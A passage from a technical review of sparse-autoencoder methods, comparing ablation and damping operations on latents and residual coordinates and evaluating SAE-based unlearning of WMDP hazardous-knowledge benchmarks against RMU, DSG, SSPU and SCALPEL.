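Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, proposed a method that adjusts the damping to each activation. They call it attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP). Let $f_m(a)$ be the density of a unit's activations at the value $a$ on texts with concept $m$. If all $k$ concepts are equally common, the probability that an activation $a$ came from the target concept $i$ is

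$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{f_i(a)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} f_m(a)}.$$

APP replaces $a$ with $(1-\pi_i(a))\,a$ if $a$ lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's average, and otherwise leaves it alone.

For example, a unit might respond to two concepts, with activations that average 4 on the target and 1 on the other. Both distributions are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1. At an activation of 4, the target's density is 90 times the other's, so $\pi$ is 0.989 and APP reduces the activation to 0.04. At 2.5 the densities are equal, and APP halves the activation. APP leaves an activation of 1 unchanged because it is outside the target's range. The unit's AUROC is 0.983, so AURA multiplies every activation by 0.034. The table shows the result of each operation on the three activations.

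| Operation | 4 (typical of the target) | 2.5 (ambiguous) | 1 (typical of the other concept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Range masking | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptive damping | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AURA | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| APP | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1 |

AURA removes almost all of this unit's activity for the other concept, although the unit separates the two concepts well. This would matter less for a latent that doesn't activate for the other concept.

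### Latents and residual coordinates under each operation

Fereidouni and colleagues compared these operations on Gemma-2-2B, using residual coordinates after the last block and the latents of four SAEs. Their five datasets covered parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and DBpedia categories.

They first measured how well each unit separates the concepts in a dataset. Let $H$ be the entropy of a distribution (a measure of its spread) and $M$ the average of the $k$ distributions $f_i$. The unit's separability is

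$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

The score is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept, and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The average was 0.31 to 0.41 for residual coordinates, depending on the dataset, and 0.43 to 0.71 for the latents of two of the SAEs. Part of this gap comes from a rule that gives a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept, which favours units that rarely fire.

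The researchers then suppressed one concept at a time and measured the drop in accuracy and in the model's confidence in the right answer. For each measure, they subtracted the average drop on the other concepts from the drop on the target. Four SAEs, five datasets and two measures gave 40 comparisons between latents and residual coordinates. Latents scored higher in 38 of them with APP and in all 40 with AURA, but in only 19 with full masking, which zeroes the units most active on the target. The comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same texts and the same results for residual coordinates, but the contrast between the operations is large.

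The table gives more detail for two of the datasets and one of the SAEs, which has about 65,000 latents. Each cell shows the drop in accuracy on the target concept, the average drop on the others, and the rise in perplexity.

| Dataset | Operation | Residual coordinates | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Full masking | 71.0 / 59.4 / 22.9 | 67.6 / 67.6 / 1.7 |
| | AURA | 12.8 / 6.5 / 1.2 | 61.5 / 20.9 / 0.4 |
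| | APP | 27.6 / 5.1 / 0.6 | 58.1 / 27.8 / 0.3 |
| News topics | Full masking | 28.4 / 18.7 / 16.9 | 67.4 / 7.1 / 4.8 |
| | AURA | 15.1 / 3.9 / 2.1 | 59.3 / 1.5 / 0.6 |
| | APP | 35.6 / 0.8 / 0.4 | 62.4 / 2.2 / 0.2 |

Zeroing the latents for one part of speech, such as nouns, harmed the other parts of speech exactly as much. The other three SAEs gave the same result. But zeroing latents raised perplexity on general text by only 1.7 to 5.9 across the four SAEs, compared with 22.9 for zeroing residual coordinates.

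Zeroing latents for one news topic lowered the model's confidence in the right answer by 43 points both on that topic and on the others. The effect seems specific if judged only by accuracy, because the model still usually picked the right answer on the other topics.

The AURA results are the strongest evidence for latents. On four of the five datasets, damping this SAE's latents removed more of the target concept than damping residual coordinates, harmed other concepts less and raised perplexity less. Comparing the two at equal target removal would therefore probably not change the result.

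The results for APP are harder to interpret because it removed much less of the target from residual coordinates than from latents. On parts of speech, the latents have a slightly higher difference score, 30 points against 22. But they lost one point elsewhere for every two lost on the target, compared with one for every five for the residual coordinates. If the residual coordinates were edited more strongly, either kind of unit might score higher.

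The perplexity results differed in a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. Damping its latents was again more selective among the labelled concepts in most cases. But with APP, perplexity rose by 1.3 to 7.1 for latents and by less than 0.3 for residual coordinates. Llama Scope, the SAE collection that the researchers cite, was built for Llama-3.1-8B, so its SAEs may reconstruct the retrained model's activations poorly.

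### Reading studies that only zero their units

In Fereidouni and colleagues' experiments, latents appeared no more selective than residual coordinates under full masking, but more selective under AURA, with the same model, SAEs and texts. Equal selectivity under zeroing is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of unit are equally entangled with other concepts. Similarly, when zeroing a set of latents does a lot of damage, as it did to education labels in Shan and Mueller's work on stereotypes, damping the same latents might do less.

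Comparisons that use a different operation for each kind of unit are also hard to interpret. In the SHIFT experiment, Marks and colleagues set neurons to their averages but latents to zero. This mismatch could have made the neurons look better or worse, because in Llama-3.2-3B mean ablation raised perplexity more than zeroing did but harmed other categories less.

Zeroing still has the advantages that it needs no labelled text and that its result is simple to interpret as what the model does without the unit. AURA and APP need examples of both the target and what the researcher wants to preserve. APP also assumes that every activation comes from one of the listed concepts. If the list contains only four news topics and a recipe produces an activation in the range for sport, APP will shrink that activation as though the recipe were a sports story.

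It is also unclear how far the advantage of damping latents extends. Fereidouni and colleagues edited the model just before its output layer, and only at the label token, so their edits could not disturb later blocks the way an edit halfway through the model can. They also did not test neurons from the MLP's hidden layer. In other work, those neurons formed much smaller circuits than coordinates of the block's output did.

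Damping could also allow a fairer comparison of two methods' side effects. Researchers usually strengthen a zero ablation by adding units, which brings in units less specific to the target. With damping, they can keep the same units and lower $\alpha$ from 1 towards 0 until both methods have the same effect on the target before comparing side effects.

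## Unlearning with latents and the damage to unrelated knowledge

Side effects matter especially in unlearning. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made the first direct test of latents for unlearning. They tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from the chat versions of two small Google models, Gemma-2B and its successor Gemma-2-2B. Clamping latents removed much of this knowledge, but in Gemma-2-2B it also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects more than an existing fine-tuning method did.

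### Questions the model answers correctly in any order

The WMDP biology test has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing would get about 25 percent right. Gemma-2B answered 560 correctly (44 percent), and some of those must have been lucky guesses. Farrell and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the options in all 24 possible orders, a filter that *SAEBench* later adopted. That left 172 questions for Gemma-2B. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) counted 522 for Gemma-2-2B in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*.

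The filter is strict. If Gemma-2B knew $k$ answers and guessed the rest, then

$$k + \tfrac14(1273-k) = 560,$$

which gives a $k$ of about 322. The filter kept only about half that number.

Even these questions don't all test knowledge of biology. The longest option is correct in 42 percent of the full set, and when the researchers left out the question, Gemma-2B still chose the right answer in every ordering of the options for 39 of its 172 questions. An edit that removed all the model's knowledge of biology and nothing else might leave those 39 answers unchanged, so an edit that changes them might be disturbing how the model handles multiple-choice tests.

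To measure side effects, the researchers applied the same filter to MMLU questions on US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, which left 97 questions for Gemma-2B and 300 for Gemma-2-2B. They also measured the added loss on 50,000 tokens of web text.

### Choosing latents by how often they fire

The main selection method needs two collections of text. The forget set consists of papers related to the hazardous topics, and the retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers then took these steps:

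1. For each latent, compute the share of tokens on which it fires in each set.
2. Discard every latent whose share in the retain set exceeds a threshold, such as 1 percent.
3. Rank the remaining latents by their share in the forget set and take the top 10, 20 or 50.
4. While the model runs, clamp each chosen latent to a fixed negative value wherever it fires, and leave it alone elsewhere.

Multiplying the latent's activity by a negative number instead gave similar unlearning with more side effects, especially when the researchers edited several latents.

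Firing rates are easy to compute, but they measure activation, which earlier experiments showed to be a poor predictor of an edit's effect. The choice of retain set is another weakness. Most Wikipedia text has nothing to do with biology, so a latent for ordinary cell biology could pass the threshold as easily as one for something dangerous. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, instead used harmless biology texts for the contrast and raised the firing threshold slightly because they found latents were rarely exactly zero.

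For Gemma-2B, Farrell and colleagues also used gradients to estimate which 20 latents contributed most to each correct answer. They clamped each latent to −20 and kept those that changed the answer without causing errors on more than a few MMLU questions. This worked slightly better than choosing latents by firing rate. About 3 to 5 percent of the candidates greatly increased the loss without improving the unlearning, so it is worth checking each latent separately before editing a whole set.

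### The fine-tuning baseline

The comparison method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the test questions. RMU changes the weights of three consecutive layers. If $h(t)$ is the original model's activation at token $t$ and $h'(t)$ is the fine-tuned model's, training minimises

$$\underset{t\,\in\,\text{forget}}{\text{mean}}\;\|h'(t)-c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\underset{t\,\in\,\text{retain}}{\text{mean}}\;\|h'(t)-h(t)\|^2.$$

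Here $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ is a large number. The first term pushes the activation at every token of hazardous text towards the same long, random vector, which later layers cannot use. The second term keeps activations on other text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

RMU is a demanding baseline because it trains many weights directly to limit side effects, whereas the method based on firing rates only excludes latents that fire too often on the retain set. In Zephyr-7B, a larger chat model, RMU lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 63.7 to 31.2 percent but overall MMLU accuracy only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. Accuracy on college biology held up, but accuracy on introductory virology, which is closer to the target, fell sharply. RMU used WikiText as its retain set, which gave it little information for distinguishing hazardous biology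 from ordinary virology.

### Clamping one latent

Farrell and colleagues began with a single latent, number 9163, in an SAE they trained on layer 9 of Gemma-2B's 18 layers. It fires on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.9 on the WMDP questions and 2.6 on an equal amount of web text.

They clamped this latent to different values and measured the model's answer to one question on which it fires. Zeroing the latent had no visible effect, and the model still gave the correct option a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift to one of the wrong options, which reached a probability above 0.99 by about −20. Up to this point, the added loss on web text was very small. Stronger clamps left the model on the same wrong answer and raised the added loss by several orders of magnitude,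 though it remained low in absolute terms.

At a token where the latent fires at 10, zeroing it moves the activation by 10 units and clamping it to −10 moves it by 20. The answer therefore began to change only when the edit was about twice the size needed to remove the latent completely. The model could evidently answer the question without this latent, perhaps because other latents or the error term carried the same information. The clamp worked by adding a negative amount of "evolution", which ordinary text never produces.

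It is doubtful that the clamp erased the fact, because a model without it should divide its probability among the options, and Gemma-2B instead gave a wrong answer as much probability as it had given the right one. It was right in 5 of the 24 possible orders of the options, close to the 6 expected from guessing. For other latents and questions, the answer became wrong in anywhere from 2 to 24 of the orders. Farrell and colleagues distinguish destroying knowledge from replacing it with something false, and leave open which is easier or more desirable.

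A later experiment supports the view that suppressing a latent can change what a model writes without changing what it knows. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, researchers suppressed one latent for French in Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it, and it kept its MMLU accuracy. Small side effects are less impressive if the model still has the knowledge that the edit was meant to remove. The researchers suspect that edits to neurons may be just as shallow.

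In Farrell and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at any clamp value down to −30. This is encouraging, but with no new errors among 97 questions, the true rate of new errors could still be about 3 percent. A latent for evolution should also rarely activate on US history questions, so questions about ordinary evolutionary biology would have been a harder test.

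As a control, the researchers clamped other latents that were active on the same question. Some had no effect on the answer, while others changed it but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only latents related to biology removed much knowledge with few side effects.

### Clamping ten or more latents

Clamping one latent affects only some of the questions, so Farrell and colleagues next clamped 10, 20 or 50 at a time in Gemma-2-2B. They used a public SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, set the clamped latents to values between −1 and −100, and compared the results with RMU at a range of settings.

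The strongest clamps removed about as much WMDP knowledge as RMU did. At similar levels of unlearning, they lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did but appeared to add less loss on web text. Clamping 10 latents added less loss than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of latents made no clear difference to MMLU accuracy. As the two-neuron example showed, clamps of this size can do damage even when a latent activates only weakly on unrelated text.

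Muhamed and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B with a denser SAE at the same layer. For each method, they tried many settings and, as in *SAEBench*, reported the one that removed the most WMDP knowledge while keeping at least 99 percent of MMLU accuracy. MT-Bench, a test of conversation, is scored out of 10. The other figures are percentages of the questions that the unedited model answered correctly in every order of the answer choices.

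| Method | WMDP biology | Human ageing | All four MMLU subjects | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
| Clamped latents | 59.2 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 7.21 |

RMU lowered WMDP accuracy by 50 points and clamping lowered it by 41. On 522 questions, the gap is about 48 answers, too many to be noise in the test. The MT-Bench scores are too close to show which method is better. The original finding therefore held up, although the gap was moderate, and methods that first check whether the whole input concerns the target have since done better.

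After the latents were clamped, the model stopped answering about three MMLU questions correctly, all in human ageing, the subject closest to biology. Accuracy in the other three subjects stayed at 100 percent. With so few questions, this could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the chosen latents represent biology in general.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy later helped to build their test into *SAEBench*, which showed that unlearning worked best in early layers. In the last layers tested, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, it hardly worked at all when side effects were kept within the permitted limit. Widening the SAE from 16,000 latents to a million didn't help in these layers, although Farrell and colleagues had suggested that wider SAEs might. By these layers, the model may already have retrieved the answer and moved it to the last token, where the latents for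 the topic no longer fire.

### Why exam scores and loss can disagree

Clamping latents reduced MMLU accuracy more than RMU did, but it increased loss on web text less. Both results can be true because the two methods spread their changes differently.

Suppose ten clamped latents each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens in unrelated text, independently of one another. The edit then changes about 1 percent of tokens. If it adds 1 to the loss at each of these and nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by 0.01. But an exam question may be 100 tokens long, and the probability that at least one of them triggers the edit is

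$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The last token can attend to every earlier token, so one large disturbance anywhere in the question may make the answer wrong. Most questions are therefore at risk, even though the average loss has barely changed.

Now suppose that fine-tuning adds 0.05 to the loss at every token. The average loss rises five times as much, but the probability of a correct answer falls only from 0.90 to about 0.86. The model still gets the question right, so its exam score doesn't change.

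Some of the loss RMU adds on web text may also be intended, because web text contains a little biology and RMU is supposed to ruin the model's predictions on some of it. If 1 percent of the text resembled the forget set and the loss on that portion rose by 5, the average loss would rise by 0.05. Clamping latents should have a similar but probably weaker effect. Researchers could check this by reporting the loss on biology text and on all other text separately.

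For a user who asks questions, the drop in exam accuracy is the more worrying of the two results, but it depends on the question format. After RMU, Gemma-2B chose option A on 62 percent of questions, up from 25 percent, so these tests partly measure how the altered model behaves when it has to choose a letter.

### Replacing the decoder vectors with random ones

Clamping a latent to −50 relies on its encoder to detect the topic and its decoder vector to push the activation in a certain direction. The push might work only because it is large, in which case any large disturbance would also work once the encoder had detected the topic. Farrell and colleagues had reason to suspect this because Arditi and Chughtai had found that projecting a single direction out of an RMU model's activations restored much of the lost knowledge. This suggests that RMU works partly by detecting hazardous text and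 adding a large vector that overwhelms the rest of the activation.

Farrell and colleagues tested latents for the same effect by pairing each chosen latent with a random one. Whenever the chosen latent fired, they clamped the random latent to a large negative value. This edit affected the same tokens as clamping the chosen latent would and was about as large, but pointed in an unrelated direction.

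In Gemma-2-2B, with the top 10 latents, random vectors removed much less WMDP knowledge than the latents' own directions and increased loss on web text more, so the direction affected both unlearning and damage. In the older Gemma-2B, random vectors removed as much knowledge as the latents' directions, so choosing when to intervene seems to have been enough to remove it.

The two experiments used different layers and methods of selecting latents, as well as different models. In Gemma-2-2B the researchers chose latents in layer 3 by firing rate. In Gemma-2B they chose latents in layer 9 that could change WMDP answers without affecting any MMLU answers. The second method tends to select latents that fire on the biology questions and not on the others. When the intervention depends on such selective latents firing, a disturbance in almost any direction could lower the WMDP score without lowering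 the MMLU score. The difference in results may therefore come from the selection method or the layer rather than the model.

The Gemma-2B result weakens the link between unlearning scores and superposition theory. If a random direction does equally well, the low side effects come from the encoder's choice of tokens and have little to do with the geometry of the decoder vectors. *SAEBench* also warns that success at unlearning is not evidence that the chosen latents contain the whole concept, because steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others. The same effect helps to explain how clamping could succeed where zeroing failed.

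### Zeroing a Harry Potter latent

A small student project seems to contradict the finding that zeroing does nothing. It removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Gemma-2-2B by zeroing one latent at a time, in an early, a late or the last layer. The researchers picked latents that responded strongly to the phrase "Harry Potter" and gave the model over a thousand sentence openings inspired by the books. GPT-4 then rated how much knowledge of the series each continuation revealed, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The table also shows the model's loss on four kinds of general text.

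| Latent zeroed | Familiarity | Web text | Wikipedia | The Pile (mixed text) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 2.44 | 2.55 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Layer 3 | 0.010 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 2.54 | 1.42 |
| Layer 20 | 0.008 | 2.88 | 3.59 | 2.42 | 1.37 |
| Layer 25 | 0.012 | 2.77 | 3.22 | 2.39 | 1.39 |

Each ablation lowered the familiarity score by about 95 percent, but the damage was also severe. On web text, a 0.49 rise in loss means perplexity rose by 63 percent, and even the mildest ablation raised it by 39 percent.

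The column for code suggests that the latents were not the main cause of the damage. A latent for Harry Potter should almost never fire on computer code, so zeroing it would have had almost no effect there if the researchers had kept the SAE's reconstruction error. Yet the loss on code rose by 0.27 to 0.32. The most likely explanation is that they passed only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, which introduced errors at every token. Farrell and colleagues measured this effect separately by replacing Gemma-2-2B's activations with the reconstruction from a public SAE, without editing any latents. The loss on web text rose by 0.86, more than the entire increase in the Harry Potter experiment.

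The loss of familiarity is hard to interpret for the same reason. A model whose predictions have become this much worse will write poorer continuations about everything, and the unedited model scored only 0.177. It is also suspicious that three different latents gave nearly the same result. The automatic label for the one in layer 3 was about Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, and the label for the one in layer 20 was about fictional characters in general. Running the model with the SAE in place and every latent untouched would have shown how much of the drop came from the reconstruction. Zeroing a random latent would also have been a useful check.

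### No test of neurons

Superposition theory predicts that ablating latents does less damage to unrelated knowledge than ablating neurons. Neither Farrell and colleagues nor the Harry Potter project ablated any neurons, so their results cannot test this prediction. Clamping latents could do a great deal of damage and still do less than ablating neurons would. Clamping latents also performed worse than RMU, but that isn't evidence against the prediction either, because RMU adjusts many weights at once and trains them to limit the damage.

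The method closest to neuron editing in the same tests is SSD (selective synaptic dampening), which shrinks individual weights that matter more for the forget set than for other data. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that SSD lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 13.5 points on hazardous biology and by 17.4 points on MMLU. When Muhamed and colleagues compared methods on Gemma-2-2B, allowing very little damage, SSD left 99.4 percent of the WMDP answers correct. These results fit the idea that small units of a network are too entangled to edit separately, but SSD edits weights rather than neurons, and several fine-tuning methods that don't select individual weights did almost as badly under the same limit.

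*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides better evidence that entanglement itself causes damage. Researchers trained six small models on English Wikipedia with a method that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. They removed biology from each model with three standard unlearning methods, including RMU. At equal levels of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other text as the least separated ones under two of the methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. The data and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the difference must come from how the models stored their knowledge.

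This supports the first half of the argument for latents, that shared structure makes edits harmful. The second half, that an SAE's latents separate what the model has mixed together better than its neurons do, needs a direct test. Researchers could run Farrell and colleagues' procedure on neurons from the MLP's hidden layer, with the same forget set, retain set and questions. They would have to change the selection rule, because neurons are active to some degree on most text and a threshold on firing rate would exclude nearly all of them. They could instead rank neurons by their estimated effect on the answers, as Farrell and colleagues did for latents in Gemma-2B. They could then compare the damage from editing neurons with the damage from editing latents when both edits remove the same amount of WMDP knowledge.

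## Restricting unlearning to relevant inputs

Latents chosen for biology sometimes fire on text about other subjects, and clamping them to large negative values can then do a lot of damage. Between March 2025 and September 2026, four groups published methods meant to avoid editing on such text or to make the edit more precise. All four report unlearning roughly as well as RMU, but much of the improvement seems to come from choosing better when to intervene, which may not require an SAE.

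### Raising the threshold for clamping

Khoriaty and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-2-2B and a public SAE on layer 7. Their method takes four steps:

1. Compute how often each latent fires on hazardous biology papers and on harmless biology texts.
2. Discard latents that fire often on the harmless texts, and keep the 5 or 10 that fire most on the hazardous ones.
3. At each token, check whether any of these latents exceeds a threshold slightly above zero.
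4. In the version called Clamp Prime, clamp the latents that exceed it to −300. In Refusal Clamp, clamp a different latent instead, one whose automatic label concerns refusal, to −500.

The table shows the best result for each method. Guessing would give about 25 percent on both tests.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.807 |
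| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.823 |

The combined score is $R_{\text{good}}(1-R_{\text{bad}})$, where $R$ is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that survives the edit. Refusal Clamp scores highest because it removed the most hazardous knowledge, but both clamps had larger side effects than RMU. Refusal Clamp lost 12 percent of the above-chance accuracy on MMLU, while RMU lost none. The comparison slightly favoured the clamps, since RMU had only Wikipedia text as its example of what to preserve. There are no figures for static clamping, the original method of Farrell, Lau and Conmy, so the benefit of the higher threshold is unknown.

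Refusal Clamp helps explain why clamping works. The biology latents only determine when the edit is applied, and the vector it adds has nothing to do with biology. The negative sign pushes the model away from refusal, so the edit cannot work by making the model decline to answer. A push of 500 units is more than three times the length of a typical activation at layer 12 of the same model, and it probably overwhelms whatever else the activation contains. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the edited model by adding an optimised string of text to a question, it produced gibberish.

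### Checking the whole input first

A clamp that acts token by token can be set off by one stray word. Muhamed and colleagues avoid this in Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG) by first deciding whether the input as a whole concerns the forbidden topic:

1. For each latent, average its squared activity over the forget set and over the retain set, and divide the first average by the second.
2. Keep the latents with the highest 5 percent of ratios. From these, choose the 10 to 20 with the highest average on the forget set.
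3. For each text $x$ in the retain set, compute $\rho(x)$, the share of tokens on which at least one chosen latent fires. Set the threshold $\tau$ so that 95 percent of these texts fall at or below it.
4. Compute $\rho$ for each new input. If it is at most $\tau$, leave the input alone.
5. If it is above $\tau$, clamp every chosen latent to $-c$ at every token, including tokens where the latent was silent.

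Muhamed and colleagues justify the squared activity in step 1 through Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a loss is to a parameter. Take the SAE's reconstruction loss and its gradient with respect to the decoder vector $d_j$:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\partial d_j}\right\|^2 = 4\,z_j^2\,\|e\|^2.$$

If the reconstruction error $e$ has about the same size everywhere, this quantity is proportional to $z_j^2$. But the loss here is the SAE's, not the language model's. A second theorem links squared activity to the latent's influence on the model's output, but only under further assumptions. The selection therefore still relies on when latents fire, which was a poor guide to an edit's effects in other experiments.

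On Gemma-2-2B, DSG lowered accuracy on the filtered WMDP biology questions from 100 to 29.6 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for RMU and 59.2 percent for static clamping. All three methods kept about 99 percent accuracy on the 305 MMLU questions. With DSG, the model missed about two of them, both on human ageing. Its score on the conversation test MT-Bench rose from 7.36 to 7.78, which is probably noise, since an edit that leaves most inputs unaffected has no obvious way to improve the model's responses to them.

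DSG's score is suspiciously close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The older Gemma-2B could answer 23 percent of its filtered questions from the options alone. If the share is similar in Gemma-2-2B, a model that had lost only its biology would score about

$$0.23 + 0.77\times 0.25 \approx 0.42.$$

A score of 0.30 suggests that DSG also disrupts the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions whenever the gate opens.

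The size of the edit supports the same conclusion. If a researcher clamps 20 latents to −500 and their decoder vectors are roughly at right angles, the scaled vectors add up to one with a length of about $500\sqrt{20}\approx 2{,}200$, many times that of an ordinary activation. This sum is the same at every token, so later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the text is about. That would also explain why results hardly changed for clamp strengths between 100 and 500.

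DSG did well on a second benchmark, MUSE, for which the researchers fine-tuned the model on news articles or books and then tried to make it forget them. On news, DSG reduced the model's score for knowledge of the articles it was meant to forget from 29.5 to 0.4, while RMU reduced it only to 26.6. The score on material it was meant to keep fell from 26.8 to 25.7 with DSG and to 26.4 with RMU. However, a model that had never read the articles could probably score above 0.4 by making plausible guesses, so this too looks more like disruption than clean forgetting.

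### Using latents to guide weight changes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, use latents during training and leave the finished model without an SAE or a gate. Their method, SSPU, modifies RMU as follows:

1. Rank latents by their squared activity on the forget set, considering only those with a high ratio to the retain set. Take the top $K$ as "relevant", and the $K$ latents with the lowest activity on the forget set as "irrelevant".
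2. Construct a set of perpendicular axes that spans the decoder vectors of each group. Call the two sets $U_{\text{rel}}$ and $U_{\text{irr}}$.
3. In each training step, draw a random vector, project it into the irrelevant subspace and scale it to a fixed length. Call the result $c$.
4. Adjust the input weights of the MLP blocks in layers 1 to 3 to reduce

$$\|h'_{\text{forget}}-c\|^2+\alpha\|h'_{\text{retain}}-h_{\text{retain}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_p\|(I-U_{\text{rel}}U_{\text{rel}}^{\top})(p-p_0)\|^2.$$

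The first two terms are the same as RMU's, except that the target vector must lie in the irrelevant subspace. The third term penalises changes to a weight vector $p$ from its original value $p_0$ that fall outside the relevant subspace.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Their baselines include steering with a single latent for cyber threats. According to the published formula, this steering adds a multiple of the latent's decoder vector to every activation, whether or not the latent fires, so it is cruder than static clamping.

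| Method | WMDP cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| One latent, strength −200 | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One latent, strength −500 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |

SSPU forgot more than RMU, scoring 23.9 on the cybersecurity questions, which is 3.2 points lower and slightly below chance. It did about 1 point better on average across the other three tests. These differences are small and come from a single random seed. RMU was also only 2 points above chance on the cybersecurity questions, so by this measure there was little more knowledge for SSPU to remove.

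It is also unclear whether the latents' directions caused the improvement. The method builds the two subspaces separately, so they need not be perpendicular. Wang and colleagues used 1,024 latents to build them. If each subspace has 1,024 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions and they are otherwise unrelated, a vector in one has about 44 percent of its squared length in the other. The published algorithm also changes the random vector at every step, so the single activation closest on average to all these targets is near zero, whichever subspace they come from. Repeating the training with random subspaces of the same size would show whether the latents matter.

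### Training latents to separate the target from similar text

Ordinary SAEs may be poorly suited to narrow targets, such as everything a model knows about one person. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, attribute this to the training objective. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated parts, where part $j$ has an average squared length $E_j$ and the SAE captures a fraction $C_j$ of it. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reconstruction loss is

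$$\sum_j E_j(1-C_j).$$

In one layer of a small Qwen model, the three strongest background directions had about 329 times as much variance as the three strongest directions left in the target text after the researchers removed that background. Capturing 1 percent more of the background therefore reduces the loss more than three times as much as capturing the whole target, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning any latent specific to the target.

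Their method, SCALPEL, trains a new SAE for each unlearning task. They tested it on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, after fine-tuning three small models on the answers. The steps are:

1. Rewrite the facts about each author to be forgotten in many ways, for example as biographies, as new questions, and by translating them into another language and back.
2. Record the model's activations on these texts and on text to be preserved, at the fourth layer from the end.
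3. Train an SAE with a further loss that encourages tokens about the same author to activate similar latents, and tokens from preserved text to activate different ones.
4. Score each latent by its average contribution on an author's texts divided by its average contribution on preserved text, and keep those above a threshold.
5. While the model runs, subtract $\alpha$ times the contribution of every selected latent wherever it fires, keeping the reconstruction error.

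For a token $i$, the further loss in step 3 is

$$-\log\frac{A_i^+}{A_i^+ + A_i^-},$$

where $A_i^+$ adds up its similarities to tokens about the same author and $A_i^-$ its similarities to preserved text, after an exponential that gives more weight to close matches. The main version of SCALPEL also divides the latents into a block for shared structure and a block for the targets, and edits only the second.

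TOFU is a harder test of side effects than MMLU history questions. Its forgotten and retained authors come from the same process and are split at random, so the texts about them are very similar. The table shows the best margin each method reached during tuning. The margin is the average probability of the correct answer on retained and held-out questions minus the average on forgotten questions, so higher is better.

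| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL, two blocks | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

The contrastive SAEs tied with RMU and far outperformed the standard SAE. The comparison did not include clamping at a fixed value, but the standard SAE row is close to it, since that edit also acts only where latents fire. The final benchmark, with five random seeds per model, gave similar results. Training a separate block for the targets did not improve the margin, although it made the latents much more selective. The top latents' scores in step 4 averaged 1.9 for the standard SAE, 4.0 for the contrastive SAE and 24.5 with two blocks.

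The scores also limit how far the edit can shift activations on preserved text on average. If every selected latent scores at least $s_{\min}$, the average shift is at most $\alpha/s_{\min}$ times the latents' total average contribution on the target text. At the threshold of 12.7, which worked best for the contrastive SAE on Qwen, this is about 8 percent of the corresponding limit on the target text. Zehavi and colleagues note that this limits the size of the shift, not its effect on behaviour. When they tested latents individually, those with higher scores did less damage on average for the same amount of forgetting, but there were many exceptions.

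### Whether the gate does the work

Any method that leaves most inputs alone will have few side effects on average, whatever it does to the rest. Suppose a gate applies an edit on 1 percent of unrelated four-choice questions, and the edit reduces the model to guessing. If the model answered all the questions correctly before, its accuracy falls only to 99.25 percent, which would satisfy the 99 percent limit in Muhamed and colleagues' comparison. The result would be the same whether the edit ablated a latent, ablated a neuron or added random noise.

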